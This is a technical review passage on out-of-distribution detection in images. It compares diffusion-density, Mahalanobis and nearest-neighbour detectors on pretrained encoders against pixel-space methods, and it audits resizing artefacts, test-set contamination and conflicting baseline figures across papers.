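Both detectors improve with encoder size, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 and then to 0.005. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the encoder improves. They found a similar convergence with Qwen3 language models on one of two text benchmarks. On the other, the detectors were already close with the smallest model. The ImageNet-200 trend comes from three encoders in one family, and which detector is better changes twice.

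A larger encoder can improve one result and worsen another. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, moving from the small to the large DINOv3 raises the Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.864 to 0.970 but lowers it on SVHN from 0.997 to 0.983. The encoder's generation makes a bigger difference on SVHN, where the AUROC for the base-sized models is 0.761 with DINO, 0.829 with DINOv2 and 0.990 with DINOv3.

With DINOv2, AUROC on SVHN still depends heavily on the detector. It is 0.698 for ReSCOPED, 0.829 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.868 for Bhuyan's diffusion density and 0.978 for nearest neighbours. All four use the same base-sized encoder, although the two studies may have resized the images differently.

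### Road scenes

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) fitted the same density models to features from several encoders. Their in-distribution data came mainly from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken from a car. One encoder was the image network of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description. The table gives FPR95 for a normalizing flow; lower is better.

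| Encoder | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Lens flare | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| DINO | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

DINOv2 is the weakest of the four encoders on fog, flare and snow. Keser and colleagues tested larger versions of it than Bhuyan did, with a different density model and full-size photographs, so its difficulty with corrupted images is not limited to enlarged CIFAR images or to diffusion models. The FPR95 for DINOv2 fell to zero when the scene and the conditions changed together, as in photographs of Indian roads.

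The choice of density model matters for some encoders. With Grounding DINO features, replacing the flow with a mixture of Gaussians raises the FPR95 on inserted objects from 0.02 to 0.58. With the largest convolutional version of CLIP, the mixture does better than the flow on real obstacles, with an FPR95 of 0.23 against 0.37.

One comparison uses a ResNet-50 and a mixture of Gaussians and changes only the pretraining. Replacing ImageNet training with CLIP's raises the AUROC on real obstacles from 0.76 to 0.90, but lowers it on fog from 0.92 to 0.85 and on rain from 0.94 to 0.85. Broader training on captions appears to make new objects easier to detect and changes in weather harder to detect. This trade-off does not always occur, since with a Swin transformer and a flow, Grounding DINO's training does better than ImageNet's on all four tests.

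In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues used a diffusion model on features to mark unfamiliar regions within an image. On standard road-scene benchmarks, it matched or beat the best existing methods without training on outliers. On their own benchmark, where 150 kinds of indoor and outdoor content are in-distribution, it beat earlier methods but left "much room for future improvements".

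### Corrupted images

With Bhuyan's diffusion densities, the gap between encoders is largest on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where AUROC is 0.981 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for DINOv2. Bhuyan attributes this to DINOv2's training making its features largely invariant to corruption, which helps a classifier recognise a blurred cat but makes the blur harder to detect.

The nearest-neighbour result shows that this is only partly true. Nearest neighbours have an AUROC of 0.867 on the same DINOv2 features, so the features retain much information about corruption. Most of the gap between this and the density model's 0.569 must come from the fitted density. Bhuyan describes 0.867 as a collapse, and with an FPR95 of 0.746 it is not a good result, but it is far better than the density model's.

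A single AUROC for all corruptions also hides large differences between them. An appendix to *DisCoPatch* (2025) lists results for MOODv2, a detector based on BEiTv2 transformer features, with ImageNet-1K as ID data.

| Corruption | AUROC at the mildest strength | AUROC at the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.542 | 0.622 |
| Impulse noise | 0.572 | 0.789 |
| Motion blur | 0.587 | 0.858 |
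| Gaussian noise | 0.632 | 0.933 |
| Defocus blur | 0.696 | 0.954 |
| Fog | 0.700 | 0.970 |

When corruptions are at their mildest strength, the detector does only a little better than chance on most of them. A designer may want this if the classifier still works on such images.

The best layer of the encoder also depends on the corruption. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested this on a related task in which corrupted CIFAR-100 images count as ID and equally corrupted textures as OOD. Noise hurt detection more in the deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes hurt it more in the earlier ones. Combining the layers gave a higher average AUROC than any single layer and reduced the standard deviation across corruptions to 0.166, from 0.258 for the strongest single layer. Nearly all the detectors in this section use only the final features, so part of their weakness on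 corruption may come from the choice of layer.

### House numbers and similar classes

Pixel-space detectors can still beat feature-based ones on some far-OOD data. The next table gives AUROCs listed by Bhuyan with CIFAR-100 as ID data.

| Detector | Space | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | Pixels | 0.985 | 0.568 |
| Projection Regret | Pixels | 0.945 | 0.577 |
| Diffusion density, CLIP | Features | 0.903 | 0.706 |
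| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | Features | 0.881 | 0.930 |
| EncMin2L, three encoders | Features | 0.806 | 0.892 |
| Diffusion density, DINOv2 | Features | 0.642 | 0.923 |

LMD detects house numbers well because it restores them badly when it fills in hidden parts of the image. It is worse at detecting CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which it restores almost as well as CIFAR-100's images because the two datasets look alike. DINOv2 has the opposite strengths. Its representations distinguish similar kinds of object, but the density model over them assigns high likelihood to many house numbers.

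Representation space helps most clearly on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, EigenScore reaches 0.880, the best result among the pixel-space diffusion methods in Bhuyan's comparison, while nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features reach 0.976. On the harder reverse task, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Barkley and colleagues obtained 0.943 using ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3. This is close to what other researchers achieved with encoders fine-tuned on labels.

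### Predicting an encoder's weaknesses from ID data

A designer who has no OOD examples cannot run these comparisons before choosing an encoder. Bhuyan proposes two diagnostics that need only ID images.

For differences between classes, the diagnostic is the share of the variance in log-likelihood that class membership explains. If $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of ID validation image $i$, $\bar\ell$ the overall mean, and $\bar\ell_c$ the mean over the $n_c$ images of class $c$, then

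$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar\ell_c-\bar\ell)^2}{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}$$

Suppose two cats have log-likelihoods of 10 and 12, and two ships have 20 and 22. The class means are 11 and 21, the overall mean is 16, and $\eta^2=100/104\approx0.96$. If the cats had 10 and 20 and the ships had 12 and 22, $\eta^2$ would be 0.04. Bhuyan takes a high $\eta^2$ as a sign that the density reflects fine class structure and should detect unfamiliar classes.

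For corruption, the diagnostic is the average fall in log-likelihood when ID images are slightly blurred and noisy:

$$\Delta\mu=\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{corrupt}}$$

A large drop suggests that the density is sensitive to corruption. The table shows both diagnostics and the AUROCs for the six diffusion models, with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Model | $\eta^2$ | $\Delta\mu$ | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C | SVHN |
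|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standardised | 0.096 | 282 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.977 |
| CLIP, raw | 0.133 | 180 | 0.830 | 0.887 | 0.975 |
| DINOv2, standardised | 0.243 | 81 | 0.963 | 0.568 | 0.859 |
| DINOv2, raw | 0.154 | 93 | 0.964 | 0.569 | 0.868 |
| ResNet-50, standardised | 0.109 | 4,171 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.762 |
| ResNet-50, raw | 0.071 | 691 | 0.697 | 0.926 | 0.737 |

The rank correlation between $\eta^2$ and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.771. The correlation between $\Delta\mu$ and the AUROC on CIFAR-10C is 1.0.

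Six models are too few to establish either relationship. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.771 would occur by chance in about 5% of cases, and a perfect correlation in 1 case in 720. Even these probabilities are too low, because the six models come from only three encoders, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

A density can also represent every class accurately and still have an $\eta^2$ close to zero. This would happen with ten well-separated classes whose features form clusters of identical shape and size, because the average log-likelihood would be the same in each. Calculating $\eta^2$ also requires class labels for the ID images, although the detector does not need them. Bhuyan adds that a low $\eta^2$ predicts good detection of SVHN. That would require a negative correlation, but the rank correlation in the table is +0.2.

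The perfect result for $\Delta\mu$ is weak evidence because the diagnostic and CIFAR-10C both contain blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 images, so the diagnostic is nearly a small version of the test. Bhuyan acknowledges that the result may not hold for weather or sensor noise, and recommends using corruptions that suit the application.

$\Delta\mu$ depends on the fitted model as well as the encoder. With exact densities, the standardised and raw versions for each encoder would have the same $\Delta\mu$, because the constant that separates their log-likelihoods cancels in the subtraction. For ResNet-50, however, the two values differ by a factor of six. A low $\Delta\mu$ also does not indicate how much better another detector could do on the same features. Nearest neighbours, for example, do better on DINOv2 features.

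#### Leaving out one encoder

Bhuyan tested the supposed specialisation of the encoders by removing each in turn from EncMin2L, with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Encoders | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Without CLIP | 0.829 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Without DINOv2 | 0.958 | 0.830 | 0.972 |
| Without ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.834 |

Removing any one of the three densities lowers the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13 on one kind of shift and leaves it unchanged or slightly higher on the other two. This is good evidence that the densities complement one another. The rank correlations between encoders on ID images are also good evidence of this, because they are low (0.17 to 0.39).

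This pattern is weaker evidence for the diagnostics, because it already follows from the AUROCs of the separate models. It also depends on the detector. Bhuyan's combination needs CLIP to detect house numbers (SVHN), but a nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2 alone reaches 0.978 on SVHN and 0.976 on CIFAR-100, both higher than the full combination. It needs another encoder only for corrupted images.

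#### A diagnostic based on feature geometry

Janiak and colleagues looked for an ID-only measure that predicts the performance of Mahalanobis detectors across a larger set of encoders. Theirs is the product of two quantities. One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, estimated from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ between a feature vector and its $k=50$ nearest neighbours and then averaged over the dataset:

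$$\mathrm{LID}_k(\mathbf{z})=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big]^{-1}$$

In many dimensions, most of the volume of a ball is near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the $k$-th one. The logarithms are then close to zero and the estimate is high. The other quantity, $|s|$, is the steepness of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and it measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across encoders, a lower $m|s|$ goes with better detection.

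Janiak and colleagues also use the measure to choose, from ID data, how to rescale each encoder's features. Each feature vector becomes $\mathbf{z}/\|\mathbf{z}\|^{\beta}$, where $\beta=0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives it unit length. Choosing $\beta$ this way lowers the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 to 0.353, from 0.372 with $\beta=0$ and 0.360 with $\beta=1$, a small gain compared with the differences between encoders. The rule looks for a turning point of $m|s|$ as $\beta$ varies, which is often a maximum rather than a minimum, so the relationship that holds across encoders does not hold when the features of a single encoder are rescaled.

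## Audits of image resolution, test-set contamination and copied baselines

Bhuyan tests five OOD datasets against CIFAR-10. AUROC saturates on CelebA and DTD, the only two whose original images are larger than 32×32. A detector might therefore separate them from CIFAR-10 by image quality rather than content. Bhuyan copied the pixel-space figures from other papers, whose results for the same detector on the same pair of datasets sometimes differ by more than 0.2.

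### Image resolution

Bhuyan enlarged the CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 with bicubic interpolation, but does not say how the CelebA and DTD images were resized to 224×224. The paper links to no code that would show this. If those images were resized directly from their original size, they kept much finer detail than the CIFAR images.

A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so it can hold at most 16 light-dark cycles across its width, and enlarging it adds no detail. A CelebA image 178 pixels wide can hold 89 cycles, and a large texture photograph shrunk to 224 pixels can hold 112. DINOv2 cuts its input into patches of 14×14 pixels. When a CIFAR image is enlarged sevenfold to 224 pixels, each patch covers only four original pixels, smoothly blended, while a patch of a face or a texture could contain real edges and grain.

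Heng and colleagues found that this difference alone can produce saturation. They ran DiffPath, their pixel-space detector, with a diffusion model that takes 64×64 inputs, so they had to enlarge CIFAR images and shrink faces and textures. They then repeated the test after first shrinking the larger images to 32×32 and enlarging everything in the same way. These are the AUROCs:

| ID data | OOD data | Direct resizing | Matched resizing |
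|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.964 |

Direct resizing makes a detector that cannot distinguish faces from CIFAR-10 at all appear almost perfect. Like Bhuyan's detectors, it is then near-perfect on CelebA and textures and weaker on SVHN and CIFAR-100. The images here were enlarged only twofold, so a sevenfold enlargement could leave a stronger cue.

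Nobody has tested whether Bhuyan's detectors use this cue, but there is evidence that faces can be detected without it. Barkley and colleagues shrank the faces to 32×32, and their single Gaussian still detected them almost perfectly. Bhuyan's DINOv2 density must also respond to something besides blur, because it detects faces less well when the ID data is CIFAR-100 than when it is CIFAR-10, although both are equally blurred after enlargement. There is more doubt about textures, for which no comparable control exists, and about CLIP, which separates CelebA perfectly even from CIFAR-100.

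A control for resolution would not require retraining Bhuyan's density models, because they learned only from CIFAR features. It would only require shrinking the CelebA and DTD images to 32×32, enlarging them with the same bicubic filter, encoding them again and recomputing the log-likelihoods. A second test could use full-size photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, for example from ImageNet. If the detector rejected sharp pictures of cats and trucks as strongly as it rejects faces, resolution would be enough to explain the rejections.

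The OpenOOD suite resizes every test image in its CIFAR benchmarks to 32×32, the input size of its CIFAR networks. Järve and colleagues obtained 0.946 on textures with OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 encoder. Comparing this result with Bhuyan's 1.000 cannot isolate the effect of resolution, because the encoder differs too.

#### Artefacts at equal size

Images can keep traces of resizing even when they are all the same size. In *CSI* (2020), Tack, Mo and colleagues reported that two popular test sets for CIFAR-10 detectors, made by shrinking LSUN scenes and ImageNet photographs to 32×32, contained artefacts from faulty resizing. These artefacts made the images unrealistically easy to detect, and they built corrected versions of both sets.

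The same problem may affect recent results for DiffPath. Shoushtari and colleagues tested it on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64×64, after shrinking the images to 32×32. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC was 0.993 on TinyImageNet but only 0.554 on CIFAR-100, which also contains everyday objects and animals. At least nine of TinyImageNet's classes are breeds of cat or dog, and CIFAR-10 has classes for both. If a detector scored images by content and ranked those breeds like CIFAR-10's own cats and dogs, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.978. DiffPath therefore appears to respond to something other than content, and the resizing is an obvious candidate.

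Javid and colleagues repeat the TinyImageNet figure and conclude that DiffPath is "particularly effective for this specific shift". In their own tests, DiffPath reaches 0.911 on iSUN but only 0.618 on LSUN, although both are collections of scenes. Neither paper tests whether image preparation explains these differences.

### Test-set contamination

An OOD test set can also contain objects from the ID classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1K, including Textures. In some of them, more than half of the images show an object from an ImageNet-1K class. The paper introduces a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked images from 64 classes.

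Some category names in Textures (DTD) show its overlap with ImageNet-1K. DTD has the categories "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", and ImageNet-1K has classes for honeycombs and spider webs. The 2022 paper that introduced the ViM detector left out four of DTD's 47 categories because of this overlap, which reduced the set from 5,640 images to 5,160.

The effect on AUROC is simple to estimate. Suppose that a share $c$ of the OOD images really belongs to the ID distribution, and that the detector ranks them like any other ID images. If its AUROC on the genuine OOD images is $A$, the measured value is

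$$\mathrm{AUROC}=(1-c)A+\frac{c}{2}$$

If a fraction $c$ of the test set is contaminated, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only $1-c/2$, or 0.95 when $c$ is 0.1. Such contamination lowers the AUROC of any detector that works better than chance, so it cannot have caused the saturation on CIFAR-10.

Contamination could, however, explain part of the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K as ID data. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, Ding and colleagues' best label-free detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on Textures. A perfect detector would have the same AUROC if 11.4% of the Textures images were contaminated. But its FPR95 would then be 0.108, and their detector's was 0.252, so contamination is unlikely to account for the whole shortfall. A comparison on individually checked images would show how much harder the broader ID dataset makes the task.

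### Unequal pretraining data

CLIP's training set is about 8,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's, while most of the pixel-space detectors in Bhuyan's comparison learned only from the ID images. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of extra data together with the benefit of working on features. Using CLIP is still reasonable for a designer who can download it.

DTD is not fully independent of DINOv2's training data. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2024) assembled much of that data by searching the web for images similar to those in a list of curated datasets, which includes DTD. DINOv2 was therefore trained partly on images chosen because they resemble DTD's. This does not explain the saturation on textures, since CLIP and an ImageNet ResNet-50 saturate there too.

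*GradPCA* (Seleznova, 2026) concludes that whether features are pretrained is crucial in determining which detectors succeed. A ranking of density models and distance-based detectors on one encoder may therefore not hold on another.

Broader training data do not automatically help a pixel-space detector. When Heng and colleagues replaced DiffPath's CIFAR-10 diffusion model with one trained on ImageNet, its AUROC on CelebA stayed near chance (with random weights it was 0.426). But DiffPath's six summary numbers may well have left out useful information from the ImageNet model, so the experiment does not show what a pixel-space likelihood would gain from the same data.

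### Conflicting baseline figures

The pixel-space results depend heavily on who ran the detector. The table compares AUROCs from two papers, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. DoS (density of states) is a pixel-space method that uses a normalizing flow to compute several statistics for each image and rejects images with unusual values.

| Detector | OOD data | Heng and colleagues | Shoushtari and colleagues |
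|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| Corrected likelihood | SVHN | 0.921 | 0.540 |
| DDPM-OOD | SVHN | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| LMD | CelebA | 0.557 | 0.834 |
| DiffPath | SVHN | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| DiffPath | CelebA | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| DoS | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.456 |

Neither paper's values are consistently higher. Javid and colleagues follow the protocol of Shoushtari and colleagues and list the same values for all these detectors, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

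#### LMD and DiffPath

Liu and colleagues originally ran LMD with a CIFAR-10 diffusion model released by Song and colleagues and evaluated it on the full test sets. Shoushtari and colleagues used the official LMD code but trained their own diffusion models with a different framework, EDM, and tested 500 images from each dataset. At that sample size, the sampling error is about 0.013, far too small to explain a fall from 0.992 to 0.821. The change of diffusion model is the most likely cause, though neither group tested this.

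Both DiffPath figures for SVHN come from diffusion models trained on CelebA, and the later paper again uses EDM. In Heng and colleagues' experiments, the number of steps along the path hardly affected the AUROC, which was 0.916 with five steps and 0.896 with fifty. The training data had a much larger effect, moving the AUROC between 0.742 and 0.939. DiffPath is evidently sensitive to the diffusion model it uses. The two papers' results differ even more with SVHN as ID data and CelebA as OOD data, where one reports 0.979 and the other 0.328.

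#### The complexity correction

The correction for image complexity looks suspicious in the later paper, by Shoushtari and colleagues, where it changed none of the twelve AUROCs in the main comparison by more than 0.020. It greatly changed Heng and colleagues' result on SVHN. The correction works only if the log-likelihood and the compressed size are in the same units. If one were a total for the image and the other an average per colour value, the smaller term would have almost no effect. Shoushtari and colleagues do not give the units, so a mismatch is only a possible explanation.

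#### EigenScore

EigenScore's fall on CIFAR-100 against CelebA is easier to explain. In the October 2025 preprint, Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels and averaging method separately for each pair of datasets, using a validation set of 500 ID and 500 OOD images. For this pair they chose two unusually high noise levels and obtained an AUROC of 0.700. They also report an AUROC of 0.448 with a fixed set of five lower noise levels.

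Later tables list 0.427, close to the result with fixed settings. Shoushtari and colleagues also reduced their claimed improvement over the best baseline from "up to 5%" to "up to 2%" in the abstract of the conference version. The drop probably comes from no longer tuning on OOD images, although neither the preprint nor the later tables explain it. A detector for unknown kinds of input cannot rely on such tuning, so 0.427 is the fairer figure.

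#### How Bhuyan combined the figures

The LMD results in Bhuyan's table come from more than one set of experiments. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, the table lists 0.992 on SVHN, from the original model, and 0.834 on CelebA, which matches the EDM version. The EDM version scored only 0.821 on SVHN.

Bhuyan's two tables take their DiffPath figures from different sources. The AUROC on SVHN is 0.910 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.724 with CIFAR-100, but the second figure matches the EDM version of DiffPath. That version's AUROC with CIFAR-10 was 0.729, so changing the ID data made almost no difference.

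Bhuyan appears to have miscopied one representation-space baseline figure. Bhuyan lists an AUROC of 0.758 for Järve and colleagues' endpoint likelihood on textures, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Järve and colleagues report 0.840 for the endpoint likelihood and 0.758 for their top-$K$ diffusion loss.

The omission of MSMA matters more for the claim about faces. Bhuyan writes that pixel-space diffusion methods "fail to saturate" on CelebA and DTD. The DiffPath figures that support this come from a table by Heng and colleagues. The same table lists MSMA, a pixel-space detector that was near-perfect on both datasets. MSMA's result still needs replication, but a comparison that takes DiffPath from the table should include MSMA too.

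### What an AUROC of 1.000 hides

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Bhuyan's three single-encoder densities have indistinguishable AUROCs on CelebA, but their AUROCs on CIFAR-100 range from 0.770 to 0.964. The CelebA test therefore does not reveal large differences between detectors. It also does not show how far apart the ID and OOD log-likelihoods are, because AUROC depends only on their order.

Rounding hides errors as well. An AUROC appears as 1.000 if it is at least 0.9995, which allows one pair in 2,000 to be in the wrong order. Suppose that the threshold rejects a share $a$ of ID images. Every OOD image that the detector accepts then ranks above all of those rejected ID images, so the share of OOD images accepted can be at most

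$$\frac{1-\mathrm{AUROC}}{a}$$

The usual FPR95 threshold rejects 5% of ID images ($a = 0.05$), so a detector with a rounded AUROC of 1.000 accepts at most 1% of OOD images. If a designer can tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000 ID images, $a$ is 0.001 and the limit rises to 50%, so two detectors with that same rounded AUROC could accept very different shares of OOD images.

FPR95 is more informative than AUROC when AUROC is high but not saturated, since an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any FPR95. But FPR95 saturates too, and Bhuyan reports 0.000 for several detectors on both faces and textures. Researchers could then report the share of OOD images accepted at thresholds that accept 99% or 99.9% of ID images. This needs large test sets, because with 500 ID images, a threshold that rejects one in 1,000 would depend on less than one image.

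Harder test images would be more useful than reporting results to more decimal places. CelebA faces are aligned and mostly fill the frame, so small, off-centre faces from ordinary snapshots would be a harder test.

### A fair comparison of the two spaces

A fair comparison would give both detectors the same images and the same sources of knowledge. Four diffusion models would be enough to separate the effect of the space from the effect of pretraining data:

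| Space | CIFAR-10 images only | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 |
| Features | Diffusion model on an encoder trained without labels on CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model on an encoder trained without labels on ImageNet |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of modelling features instead of pixels, and comparing the columns the effect of the extra images. The encoders would have to learn without labels because the pixel models use none. The CIFAR-trained encoders in the earlier comparisons all learned from class labels, so their results cannot fill the lower-left cell.

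All four models should use the same detection score, the log-likelihood from the probability flow ODE. A second round could apply the reconstruction error to all four, since pixel-space detectors often do better with scores other than likelihood. Every image should be resized to 32×32 with the same filter before any enlargement. One team should run all the models on the full test sets with several random seeds, and publish the code and the prepared images.

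The rules for tuning also have to match. When Javid and colleagues tested DUO on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, its AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.769 after they used a separate set of CelebA images to choose its layer and noise levels. In a fair test, the designers would choose every setting from ID images alone and fix it before seeing any faces or textures.
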